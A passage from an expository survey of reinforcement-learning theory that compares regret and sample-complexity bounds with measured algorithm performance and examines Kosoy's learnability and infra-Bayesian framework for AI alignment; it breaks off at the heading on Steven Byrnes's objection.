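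Azar, Osband and Munos reached the best long-run rate in 2017, up to logarithms, with the UCBVI algorithm. It gives every action an uncertainty bonus that depends on how much the value of the next state varies. But the bonus contained an extra term that inflated the rest of the bound. As a result, in their setting, where transition probabilities are the same at every step, the best rate applied only after about H³S³A steps, or 32 million in this example. Later work showed that such a term was unnecessary. Zhang and co-authors then proved in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* that a modified algorithm matches the lower of the two curves from the first episode, again up to logarithms.

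*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) reports that the modified algorithm's bound has (log K)^5 under the square root. With a constant of 1, that bound is vacuous until about 4 billion episodes, compared with 800 if the logarithmic factor is ignored.

Regret bounds for MDPs without resets were weaker than those for MDPs with resets. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) defines the burn-in as the number of steps before an algorithm's regret reaches the best possible rate. The only earlier efficient algorithm to reach this rate had a burn-in of span^10 × S^40 × A^20, or about 10^65 steps with a span of 20, ten states (S) and four actions (A). The paper's algorithm, FOCUS, needs span² × S³A, or 1.6 million steps in the same case, and 80,000 if the designer knows the span beforehand. These figures leave out constants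 and logarithms.

An example in the paper shows that the gap between the last two numbers is real. In state 1, staying gives a reward of 1/2, while trying to leave gives no reward and succeeds only once in B attempts on average. In state 2, staying gives a reward of 1. In the first version of the example, the agent can stay in state 2 forever, and in the second it goes straight back to state 1. An agent that doesn't know which version it is in has to keep trying to leave state 1. With B = 1,000, it loses about 500 in reward in the second version, where leaving gains it nothing. A designer who knew that the span was small could rule out the first version and skip the search.

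### The best bounds in 2026

Other recent results also have excellent long-run rates that take a long time to apply. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) removes the episode length from the leading term when the probabilities don't change within an episode. But the bound adds a term of S⁸ × A³, which is 6.4 billion for ten states and four actions. It is an open question whether this term can be reduced. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the version of Thompson sampling that draws a whole MDP at the start of each episode. Its regret, averaged over worlds drawn from the agent's prior, has the best possible leading term for every prior, up to logarithms. Its lower-order term is still larger than it should be.

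The strongest result on the long-run rate dates from October 2026. Zamir and colleagues proved an expected regret of order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A(log K)²,

which is the first bound of its kind whose leading term has no logarithms at all. Earlier algorithms pay a factor of about √(log K) on every bonus, to make sure that their estimates almost never fall below the true values. The new algorithm, MORE-UCBVI, lets that factor shrink as the visits to a pair accumulate. Some estimates then do fall too low, and the proof limits how much this costs on average. AI had a hand in it. The researchers developed the problem and most of the ideas, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra helped to remove a log H factor and a log S factor.

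With H = 20, S = 10, A = 4 and all constants set to 1, the new bound is vacuous until about 50 million episodes. Its first term, which has no logarithms, becomes larger than the second only after about 3×10^13 episodes. A companion result on finding a good policy matches its lower bound only if the accuracy ε is below about 0.0017, where the best policy can earn up to 20. Reaching that accuracy would take about 4×10^11 episodes.

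A weak bound can hide an algorithm that performs well, but here the published algorithm really does start as slowly as the bound allows. One part of its bonus for an action is

4096 × H²S × log(10HS²AK⁴) / n,

where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state at that step of the episode. The algorithm caps every estimate at the largest reward still obtainable. Since n can't exceed the number of episodes, the bonus alone keeps every estimate at the cap in any run shorter than about 68 million episodes. All actions then look equally good throughout, and the agent chooses between them by whatever rule it uses to break ties. Zamir and colleagues didn't tune the 4096 and think it could probably come down significantly.

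## How far the bounds are from measured performance

Bounds for Markov decision processes often stay vacuous for millions or billions of steps, but an algorithm's loss can be far below its bound. Researchers have to run the algorithms to measure the gap.

The simplest comparison divides the number of steps a theorem allows by the number an algorithm takes. If a theorem allows 10 million and the algorithm takes 100,000, the bound is loose by a factor of 100. A bound that is loose by a similar factor on every task could still be useful, because it would rank the tasks correctly from easy to hard. Rank correlation measures how well the bound's ranking matches the measured one, and is 1 if they are the same and near 0 if they are unrelated. If an algorithm never solves some tasks, there are no step counts to compare for them, so a further test is whether it tends to solve the tasks with low bounds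 and fail on those with high bounds.

### PPO and DQN on 155 games

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) made all three comparisons in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. Their data set, BRIDGE, contains 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games, and 33 small grid worlds. In all 155, the same action in the same state always has the same result. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps, and the agent has 3 to 18 actions. Many bounds depend on facts that were unknown for these games, such as the number of states, so the researchers wrote a program that lists every reachable state, up to tens of millions per game.

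They ran two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for 5 million steps on each task. PPO trains a neural network that chooses actions, and DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table of estimates. Both explore largely at random. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks, DQN in 117, and at least one of the two in 119.

The measured count is the number of steps after which the algorithm has at least an even chance of having found an optimal policy. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with five formulas, in which T is the length of an episode, A the number of actions and S the number of states:

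- The worst-case bound, T × A^T / 2, allows enough episodes to try half of all possible action sequences.
- The covering-length bound is T × L, where L is the number of episodes of random play that gives an even chance of trying every action in every state.
- The planning-window bound is T² × A^W, where W is how many steps ahead an agent must look to choose well.
- The optimism-based bound, S × A × T, applies to R-MAX, which needs only one try of each action in each state when nothing is random.
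- The effective-horizon bound, T² × A^H, is Laidlaw and colleagues' own.

None of these bounds is a theorem about PPO or DQN, so the measured count can be higher or lower than the bound. The ratio in the table is therefore the larger number divided by the smaller, for the median task among those the algorithm solved. The last row uses one algorithm's measured count to predict the other's.

| Predictor | PPO: ratio | PPO: rank correlation | PPO: success predicted | DQN: ratio | DQN: rank correlation | DQN: success predicted |
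|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 7.2×10^10 | 0.24 | 63% | 5.5×10^10 | 0.15 | 76% |
| Covering length | 6.3×10^6 | 0.35 | 72% | 3.9×10^6 | 0.27 | 85% |
| Planning window | 1.1×10^5 | 0.69 | 75% | 8.0×10^4 | 0.58 | 85% |
| Optimism-based | 20 | 0.26 | 67% | 31 | 0.31 | 77% |
| Effective horizon | 31 | 0.81 | 86% | 67 | 0.74 | 86% |
| The other algorithm | 2.3 | 0.77 | 85% | 2.3 | 0.77 | 99% |

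The success columns give the share of tasks that each predictor, with its best cut-off, correctly classifies as solved or unsolved. These shares make the predictors look better than they are, because always guessing success would be right for 61% of the tasks with PPO and 75% with DQN. The worst-case bound is hardly better than that guess.

The optimism-based bound has the smallest ratio of the five, but it ranks the tasks poorly by difficulty. The bound depends on the number of states, and an algorithm that explores at random may find a good policy in a huge game without visiting most of its states.

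### What random play reveals

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound comes from a surprising property of these tasks. An agent can evaluate each action by taking it, playing at random for the rest of the episode, and recording its average score over many tries. In 104 of the 155 tasks, always choosing the action with the highest average is optimal. PPO solved 80 of those 104 tasks and only 15 of the other 51.

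An algorithm called GORP ("greedy over random policy") uses this directly. To settle the first action, it tries every sequence of k actions m times and plays at random after each one until the episode ends. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average score, then does the same for the second action, and so on. It has T actions to settle, with A^k sequences for each, m episodes per sequence and T steps per episode, so the total is

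T² × A^k × m = T² × A^(k + log_A m).

Laidlaw's effective horizon H is the smallest value of this exponent that gives GORP at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. It differs from the discount horizon 1/(1−γ).

For example, suppose a game lasts 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong action, and the player gets a point for every right action at the end. The worst-case bound is about 10 million steps. If the rest of the game is played at random, the average score is 10.5 after a right first action and 9.5 after a wrong one, and 30 tries of each action are usually enough to tell which is better. GORP then uses 24,000 steps and gets all 20 actions right about 80% of the time. But if the game gives points only for a perfect sequence, random play almost never scores and GORP does no better than the worst-case bound.

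The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway are closer to the first kind of game. With three actions, the worst-case bound is about 10^25 steps, but PPO and DQN both solved the task in fewer than 1.5 million. The task's effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million steps, still more than 100 times what either algorithm needed.

Calculating H requires the complete table of the game, which is also enough to calculate the best policy directly. So H helps explain why PPO and DQN succeed on these games, but an owner can't use it to forecast how well these algorithms will do in an unknown world.

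H is also less reliable for predicting the effect of a change to the task. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the grid worlds with extra rewards added as hints, and compared the predicted and measured changes in step counts. For H, the rank correlation between the two was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning-window bound did better for DQN, at 0.70. H's predictions for DQN were typically off by a factor of 12, compared with a factor of 1.9 for predicting no change at all.

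### Games with chance and other tests

GORP learns a fixed sequence of actions, which rarely works when the game involves chance. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) changed the BRIDGE games so that 25% of the time the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of its chosen one. PPO solved 96 of these games, DQN 76 and GORP only 26. A new algorithm, SQIRL, solved 69. Like GORP, it explores purely at random, but it trains a neural network on the results.

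SQIRL solved 85% of the games that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. Its step counts had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's, compared with 0.48 between PPO's and DQN's. This is good evidence that PPO often succeeds for the same reason as SQIRL. The comparison doesn't test SQIRL's proven bound, because it uses only measured step counts and the researchers tuned SQIRL separately for each game.

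Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, tested quantities that appear in regret bounds, including the diameter, which measures travel time between states and appears in UCRL2's bound. They changed small grid worlds one feature at a time and measured the regret of an algorithm tuned to each version. As they raised the chance that the environment ignores the agent's choice, the diameter grew much faster than the regret, because the diameter reflects the harder travel but not the smaller effect of mistakes. When they added states instead, the regret grew faster than the diameter.

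Conserva and Rauber also ran UCRL2 for 500,000 steps on 40 tasks without resets. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, its average regret was 0.17 on one half of the tasks and 0.28 on the other. For a world with only ten states, two actions and a diameter of 10, UCRL2's bound after 500,000 steps is about 14 million, or 27 times the maximum possible regret, so even an agent that learned nothing would satisfy it. The comparison isn't exact, because Conserva and Rauber tuned the settings of every algorithm they ran.

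Performance is even harder to predict on tasks with image input. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) introduce Pharos, a benchmark that lets an agent play the same game either from images or from a short list of numbers describing the state. They trained DQN on many versions of four games and tried to predict its regret from the diameter, the gaps between good and bad actions, Laidlaw's effective horizon, the type of input and the game. Together, these factors explained only 9% of the variation in regret.

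A separate formula for each type of input explained 60% of the variation for lists of numbers and 30% for images. DQN had higher regret with images than with lists of numbers in a small grid world, but lower regret with images in larger games. A measure such as the effective horizon can't reflect this difference, because it depends only on the rules of the game and so has the same value for both inputs. The BRIDGE results still help show which games are hard, but they concern the number of steps to an optimal policy, while Pharos measures regret within a fixed budget.

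Even the ranking of algorithms can depend on how much experience they get. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, tested several on Atari games with 100,000 steps of experience, far below the 200 million frames they were designed for. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, the dueling network, a simple design from 2016, had a median score of 0.23. Three algorithms with more elaborate designs had medians between 0.05 and 0.09. They learn the whole distribution of future rewards, the approach that had led at 200 million frames. The difference is less clear in average scores, where one of the three slightly beat the dueling network, 0.31 to 0.29.

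Korkmaz explains such reversals with a known regret formula for agents that estimate values from d features of the situation. Over K episodes, ignoring constants, logarithms and the episode length, the best achievable regret is

d√K + √d × I × K,

where I is the error that remains however well the agent sets its estimates. Suppose a small model has d = 10 and I = 0.01, and a large one has d = 100 and I = 0.001. After a million episodes, the formula gives about 42,000 for the small model and 110,000 for the large one. After 100 million it gives 3.3 million and 2 million. The order changes at about 17 million episodes, so a theorem about the long run can favour the wrong model for anyone who stops earlier.

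### Regret on the two slot machines

We can make a rough estimate by hand for UCB1 on the 0.5 and 0.6 machines if we again assume that each lever's average payout stays equal to its true odds.

| Pulls | Estimated regret | UCB1's bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 553 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 88 | 737 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 1,106 | 4 |

The estimate ignores luck, so measured regret would vary around it. The bound is loosest early on, and the ratio settles at about 4.

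Simulations also show that UCB1 is too cautious. *Conformal bandits* (2025) compared it with variants that use narrower intervals, on machines with a gap of 0.01. The variants had lower regret for every type of payout tested, and UCB1's intervals were wider than the intended 80% coverage required. In *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026), the odds drift over time and a multiplier, usually 2, sets the width of a related algorithm's intervals. Multipliers of 1 or 0.5 did better in all three settings. When drift dominated, the loss was 139 at a multiplier of 2 and 105 at 1. *Offline-to-online hyperparameter transfer for stochastic bandits* (2025) also found that the best width depends on the payouts, which an owner doesn't know beforehand.

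*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) is the closest thing to a field test. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information before each choice, such as a user's history before it recommends a film. The paper turned more than 500 existing data sets into such problems by showing the algorithm only the result of the option it chose. The best method overall used confidence intervals. A greedy method that never explores on purpose came close behind, although it has no general guarantee because it can fail arbitrarily badly when exploration matters. It often did well because the variety of situations made it try different options anyway. Methods with guarantees under weaker assumptions tended to explore too much on easy problems.

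### Narrower intervals and lost guarantees

Practitioners use narrower intervals because they usually do better in tests. UCB1's interval width is √(2 ln t / s), and according to *Design Experiments to Compare Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2026), the algorithm's logarithmic regret bound holds when the 2 is replaced by any larger number. Replacing it with 0.5 halves the width, and the theorem no longer covers the algorithm. On the two slot machines, this change lowers the estimated regret after 10,000 pulls from 88 to 31.

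The smaller constant raises the risk of very bad runs. By Fan and Glynn's result, a regret twice as large is only about three times rarer when the constant is 0.5, compared with more than 100 times rarer when it is 2. When the constant is below about 0.29, even the expected regret grows as a power of the number of pulls instead of logarithmically.

Intervals that are too narrow can make an algorithm pull the bad lever almost every time over a long run, but short simulations can easily miss this. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) tested interval widths over 2,000 steps, and very narrow intervals did best even in an environment designed to be unfavourable to greedy algorithms.

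The consequences are more serious when the theorem is about safety. SafeOpt is an algorithm for tuning a machine's settings without trying any that perform below a safety limit. For each untried setting, it estimates the performance and subtracts β times the uncertainty of that estimate, and it tries the setting only if the result is above the limit. The theorem gives a formula for β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to their knowledge, every implementation had replaced this formula with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that the large constants in the original formula may be one reason.

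Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated task with β = 2, and 2,862 runs broke the safety limit. None did when they used a valid and much tighter modern formula for β, set to allow failure in at most 1% of runs. This formula often gives intervals only slightly wider than rules of thumb such as β = 2 do, which means much of the original caution came from the proof and wasn't needed for safety.

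The modern formula still requires an upper bound on a number that measures how irregular the unknown performance curve is. When the researchers set that bound to a quarter of the true value, 1,338 of 10,000 runs broke the safety limit. They know of no way to derive this bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. Their alternative, LoSBO, requires bounds on the measurement noise and on how steeply performance can change between nearby settings, which engineers can more often supply.

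### Should a worst-case bound predict typical results?

It is fair to defend the theorems themselves by saying that worst-case bounds were never meant to predict typical results. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, and every T and A, there is a deterministic game on which the algorithm needs almost as many steps as the worst-case bound allows. A combination lock with 50 positions and three choices at each has the same T and A as the Freeway task. Any formula that uses only those two numbers gives both the same bound, so a bound high enough to cover the lock is far too high for Freeway.

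The defence is weaker for bounds that use details of the particular world. The covering length is meant to separate easy worlds from hard ones, but for PPO it was typically off by a factor of 6 million and ranked the tasks poorly. Worst-case theory is also a poor guide to choosing an algorithm for games like these. It implies that random exploration can take exponentially long, yet two algorithms that explore largely at random solved 119 of the 155 tasks between them.

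Typical results can't replace a guarantee when even one failure is unacceptable. Practitioners had reported successes using SafeOpt with a constant β, but with such a constant it still broke the safety limit in more than a quarter of simulated runs. PPO has the same problem on BRIDGE, where it failed on 60 of the 155 tasks, including 24 with the property that usually makes a game easy for it.

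## Learnability as the discount factor approaches one

One response to finite-time bounds that stay vacuous for so long is to ask only whether an agent would do well given enough time. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, made this question central to her learning-theoretic agenda for AI alignment, which she first described in 2018. In her approach, the discount factor γ determines how much time the agent has. As γ approaches 1, the discount horizon 1/(1−γ) grows, and the agent can spend longer learning and still do well.

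### One policy for each discount factor

Take the value V used for the limit guarantees, a discounted average of rewards between 0 and 1, and measure it from the very first step. The normalised regret of a policy π in an environment μ is

R_γ(π, μ) = V*_μ − V^π_μ.

It lies between 0 and 1, and for the 0.5 and 0.6 slot machines it can't exceed 0.1. A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one policy π_γ for each γ, such that in every environment μ of the class

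R_γ(π_γ, μ) → 0 as γ → 1.

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* gives this property the full name "non-anytime learnable". An anytime policy, such as UCB1, is a single policy that must do well at every horizon. A horizon-dependent family, which Kosoy calls a metapolicy, can use a different policy for each γ, and no member has to be optimal in any environment.

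Letting the policy depend on γ matters even to an agent that knows its world completely. Suppose an investment pays nothing until the agent cashes it in after N steps, then pays 1 − 1/N at every step from then on. An agent with γ = 0.9999 can wait 100 steps and get a value of about 0.98. A family of policies that wait about 1/√(1−γ) steps has regret that goes to zero as γ approaches 1. No anytime policy, which must be the same for every γ, can do this, because its regret approaches 1/N if it cashes in at step N, and it earns nothing if it never cashes in.

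For slot machines the difference is small, because a designer can use the doubling trick. The agent runs a horizon-dependent algorithm for 1,000 pulls, then restarts it from scratch for 2,000, then for 4,000, and so on. If the algorithm's regret over T pulls is at most c√T, the combined regret over T pulls is at most about 3.4c√T. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, suggest the same trick for one of their algorithms that needs to know the horizon.

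Kosoy prefers a limit in γ to a limit in time because a limit in time allows an agent to lose most of the utility. At γ = 0.99, the first 460 steps carry 99% of the total weight. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent could waste all of them, so its normalised regret could be as high as 0.99. Normalised regret also counts losses from damage the agent can't repair, which guarantees in the limit of time don't.

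### Exploring first and then committing

A simple family for the two slot machines pulls each lever m times and then sticks for ever with the one that paid more. Let Δ be the gap between the machines' odds. While exploring, the agent pulls the worse lever m times. Each of those pulls loses Δ on average and has a weight of at most 1−γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the worse lever looks at least as good as the better one with probability at most e^(−mΔ²), and choosing it costs at most Δ. So the normalised regret is at most

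(1−γ)mΔ + Δe^(−mΔ²).

The bound is smallest at m = ln(Δ²/(1−γ)) / Δ², which is positive only if 1−γ is below Δ². Otherwise the bound is at least Δ for every m, which is uninformative because no agent can lose more than Δ. The numbers for the 0.5 and 0.6 machines are as follows.

| γ | Discount horizon | Best m | Bound on normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | none | 0.1 (vacuous) |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 230 | 0.033 |
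| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 460 | 0.006 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 690 | 0.0008 |

An agent that tosses a coin has a normalised regret of 0.05. The bound falls below that only when the discount horizon reaches about 540 steps. With a gap of 0.01, the bound is vacuous until the horizon passes 10,000 steps.

An owner who doesn't know Δ can't calculate the best m, but can set m to (1/(1−γ))^(2/3). The normalised regret is then at most about 1.43 × (1−γ)^(1/3), whatever the machines' odds. This bound goes to zero as γ approaches one, so the class of all such pairs of machines is learnable. At γ = 0.9999 the bound is 0.066.

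Every policy in the family can still get permanently stuck on the 0.5 lever. With m = 460, this happens in about one run in 900. The family's regret goes to zero because the policies for larger γ explore longer before they commit.

### Which classes are learnable

If every finite subset of a countable class is learnable, so is the whole class. With the environments in a list, there is for each n a family of policies that learns the first n. At a given γ, the agent uses the family with the largest n whose regret is below 1/n in all of its n environments. That n grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the chosen family eventually covers any given environment.

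All countable classes of bandit problems are learnable. So are countable classes of environments with finitely many states, some hidden from the agent, if the agent can always get from any state to any other. The class of all computable environments is not learnable, because it includes pairs of environments in which one of two buttons permanently ruins the agent, and the harmful button is different in each.

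The other basic theorem concerns Bayes-optimal policies, which have the highest expected reward under a stated prior. If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every environment in it positive weight, a family of Bayes-optimal policies learns the class. Because the class is learnable, some family of policies has regret that goes to zero when averaged over the prior. The Bayes-optimal family has the smallest average regret, so its average goes to zero too. Its regret in any one environment is at most that average divided by the environment's weight, so it also goes to zero.

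This result matters to Kosoy because an agent acts in only one world, and she sees no reason why a policy that does well on average over many worlds should do especially well in ours. But dividing by w can make the bound much weaker. If the true world has a weight of one in a million, the average regret has to fall below 10^−8 before the proof guarantees a regret below 0.01 in that world.

### An agent has only one discount factor

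A family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, can learn the class even if its policies are arbitrary for every γ below 1 − 10^−12, as long as they are good above that. But a deployed agent has one discount factor. If its γ is 0.9999, its family can learn the class whatever the agent does, even if it always pulls the 0.5 lever.

Learnability can require very little of an agent. In one class of worlds, an arbitrary list sets the correct lever for the first N steps, where N can be any finite number, and the left lever is correct from then on. An agent that always pulls left learns this whole class, because its normalised regret is at most 1 − γ^N, which goes to zero for every N as γ approaches one. At γ = 0.9999, though, in a typical world with N = 100,000, it does about as well as an agent that picks levers at random.

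Kosoy replies that the limit is only the first stage of the analysis. She compares it to computational complexity, where researchers usually start with how an algorithm's running time grows, although they ultimately care about inputs of a particular size. The final analysis would use a fixed γ, which would make some concepts fuzzy. A trap, for example, would become any action that loses a substantial fraction of the value.

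This is a sensible way to organise research, but the comparison with running time makes learnability seem stronger than it is. A running-time result normally includes a growth rate, such as the square of the input's length, and learnability has no rate. A learnability result is more like a proof that a program eventually stops.

Kosoy's later work does require a rate. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, call a learner efficient only if it runs in polynomial time and its regret over T rounds is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem times T^(1−α), for some fixed α above zero. They point out that requiring only that regret grow more slowly than T is too weak, because a slow learner can meet that condition by delaying its calculations. Suppose a learner needs 2^k operations to process k observations. At step T it can use only the first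 log₂ T observations, which takes T operations. Its regret per step still goes to zero, but after a million steps it has used only 20 observations. It needs about 260 to rank the 0.5 and 0.6 machines reliably, and it would take about 10^78 steps to reach that number.

### A password with no trap

Learning can take far too long even in worlds where every mistake is reversible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview of the programme, gives the example of a terminal with a secret password of n binary digits. The agent enters one digit per step. If all n digits are right, it reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it stays there. If any digit is wrong, it has to start again. It gets no reward while entering digits.

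With 40 binary digits there are about 10^12 possible passwords. An agent that never repeats a guess tries half of them on average, at 40 steps each, for a total of 2.2×10^13 steps. At a thousand steps a second, that takes about 700 years.

The class of all 40-digit binary passwords is finite and learnable, but an agent with a discount horizon of a million steps, entering one digit per step, has only about one chance in 44 million of finding the password within that horizon.

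The example also rules out a kind of finite-time regret bound that Kosoy considers, which is polynomial in the world's description length and diameter, times T raised to a power below 1. Such a bound would keep regret small in any world that is simple to describe and easy to get around in. Here the description takes little more than 40 bits, and no state is more than about 80 steps from any other. A bound of 40 × 80 × √T would be about 10^10 at T = 10^13, but the expected regret by then is almost 9×10^12, even for an agent that never repeats a guess. The example doesn't contradict UCRL2's bound, because that bound also depends on the number of states, which is about 10^12.

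Kosoy attributes this to how researchers define guarantees, not to a fault in the agent. That seems right, since no agent could find the password faster. Regret compares the agent with someone who already knows the password, so it can be very large even if the agent makes no avoidable mistakes.

### Low regret inside the class, failure outside it

Learnability concerns only worlds in the class. Suppose an agent has two actions, X, which incurs no loss, and Y, which incurs a loss of 1, and sees a 0 or a 1 after each step. The class consists of bandit worlds, in which the chance of seeing a 1 depends only on the current action. Suppose the agent's policy plays Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and plays X for ever after the first departure from that pattern.

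In any bandit world where the odds are the same for both actions, the pattern soon breaks, and the agent wastes at most about 2.2 steps on average. At γ = 0.9999 its normalised regret is at most 0.00022, lower than that of explore-then-commit on the slot machines. But in a world that does alternate between 0 and 1, the agent plays Y forever and has a regret of 1, the largest possible.

Widening the class to all worlds with finitely many states removes this particular flaw, because a world with two hidden states can alternate. But an agent that learns the wider class can have the same flaw with another pattern. For example, the observation might be 1 at every step whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square larger than 1) and 0 at all other steps. A long run of that pattern is very unlikely in every world in the wider class, so a policy that misbehaves only when it sees the pattern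 still has low regret.

The example shows that the guarantee doesn't rule out this behaviour, not that ordinary learning algorithms behave this way. A simple rule outside the class could produce the pattern, so it need not be an unlikely coincidence.

Bayes-optimality excludes some of these policies. If every world in the prior ignores the agent's actions, and at least one of them gives every finite sequence positive probability, a Bayes-optimal agent never plays Y. It can play Y once the prior includes worlds that respond to actions. Suppose each 1 now gives the agent a loss of 10, and the observations contain Morse code messages saying that playing Y now will lead to a long run of 0s later. The messages are always false, but the prior gives most of its weight to worlds where such messages are true. Each time the 0s fail to arrive, the agent sees a new message with a later date. If at step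 t it thinks each Y it plays has at least an even chance of avoiding a loss of 10 at step 10t, it will play Y as long as 5γ^(9t) is above 1, which holds until about step 0.18/(1−γ). Those steps make up about 16% of its discounted future, however close γ is to 1.

A prior like that is contrived, and one that favours simpler worlds may do better. In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved a reassuring result about pure prediction. If every even-numbered bit is 0 and the others follow any pattern, a version of Solomonoff's predictor assigns a probability approaching 1 to the next even-numbered bit being 0. They left open what happens if the even-numbered bits are 0 only 80% of the time.

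### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues that the true world will generally lie outside a realistic agent's hypothesis class. A hypothesis must be simple enough for the agent to compute with, but the world is larger than the agent and may contain equally complex agents that are trying to predict it. To deal with this, Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, in which hypotheses, called laws, specify only part of how the world behaves.

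For each action, a law gives a set of probability distributions instead of just one. The theory then assumes that an adversary chooses from the set, possibly a different distribution each time, in response to everything that has happened so far. Suppose a law gives the left slot machine odds somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7 on every pull, and the right one odds of exactly 0.55. The guaranteed value of the left lever is 0.5 and that of the right is 0.55, so the best guaranteed value is 0.55. The infra-Bayesian regret over T pulls is

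T × (best guaranteed value) − (expected total reward),

for the worst adversary that the law permits. A machine whose odds drift during the day was outside the earlier class of machines with fixed odds. It fits this law as long as its odds stay between 0.5 and 0.7.

A weak law gives only a weak guarantee. If the left machine pays between 60% and 70% of the time, an agent with low regret under the weak law alone could average only 0.55. But more than one law can be true at once, and if the class also includes the narrower law that the probability is between 0.6 and 0.7, the agent must have low regret under that law too. Appel and Kosoy point out that its average reward will then be at least close to the best value that any true law guarantees.

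The definition of learnability stays the same except that laws replace environments, and both basic theorems still hold. The new definition removes the flaw in the first version of the alternating example, where only the agent's own action matters. The class can include a law that permits any observations. The flawed policy has the maximum regret under that law, because an adversary can produce 0, 1, 0, 1 forever and make it lose 1 per step, while a policy that always plays X loses nothing.

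If each 1 also adds a loss of 10, the flaw can come back. An adversary free to produce any observations would do more harm by always producing 1s, for a loss of 10 per step, than by alternating, for an average loss of 5 per step plus 1 for playing Y. Responding badly to the alternating pattern, which triggers the flaw, therefore doesn't increase the worst-case loss.

Including a law that explains enough of the favorable observations restores the protection. For the square-free pattern, it is enough to include the law that every observation at a multiple of 4 or 9 is 0. This law is not defined in terms of square-free numbers, and it leaves the other two-thirds of the observations unrestricted. Under this law, an agent that always plays X loses at most 6.67 per step. If the agent falls for the square-free pattern, an adversary can produce that pattern and make the agent lose 7.08 per step.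 The flawed policy therefore loses 0.41 per step more than it should, so low regret excludes it.

This is an advantage over classical learnability, but it depends on having laws that account for most of the good things that happen. It is unclear which class of laws would do that in an open-ended world and still be small enough to use. There is no reason to expect natural algorithms that follow the best plan for a plausible hypothesis to misbehave in this way, although the regret bound alone doesn't rule it out.

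### Infra-Bayesian bounds up to 2026

Some of these results now have rates. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved regret bounds of order √T for a broad class of bandit problems with linear structure. Appel and Kosoy improved the dependence on the number of dimensions and extended the theory to MDPs with S states and A actions that reset after H steps. Over T episodes, their regret is at most of order

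H√(S³AT),

ignoring logarithms. The earlier bound was of order H² × (SAT²)^(1/3). With S = 100, A = 4, H = 20 and constants of 1, the new bound is the smaller of the two only after about 6 million episodes. With ten states, it is vacuous for at least the first 4,000.

The analysis compares the agent with the guaranteed value because, in some worlds of this kind, regret against a stricter benchmark, the best action in hindsight, grows exponentially with the length of the horizon. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

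Kosoy and Pathak found the first special case in which a polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret of order √T, again ignoring logarithms. In this case, each action and each outcome is a point in a ball, and the reward is a linear function of both. A law is a set of linear equations that the average outcome of each action must satisfy.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of action and outcome it has learned are possible. It plays the action whose worst outcome is best, after penalising outcomes that lie far outside the ellipsoid. It repeats that action until the average outcome strays too far, then enlarges the ellipsoid to include what it saw. It only needs to enlarge the ellipsoid about log T times, losing about √T each time, and small errors in the other rounds add about another √T. The researchers originally proved a bound of order T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6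 Astra improved it to √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000.

Small generalisations make the problem intractable. If the ball of outcomes is replaced with a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, no polynomial-time learner exists unless P = NP. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where an agent that knows the law can easily find the best action, but learning is still computationally hard.

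*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent, which handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In a test where no probabilities described the uncertainty about the odds, its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical agents. For larger worlds, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* suggests merging the states of an MDP into a few coarse ones and using sets of distributions to cover the lost detail. A guarantee for the coarse model then applies to the full MDP.

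### Steven Byrnes's objection

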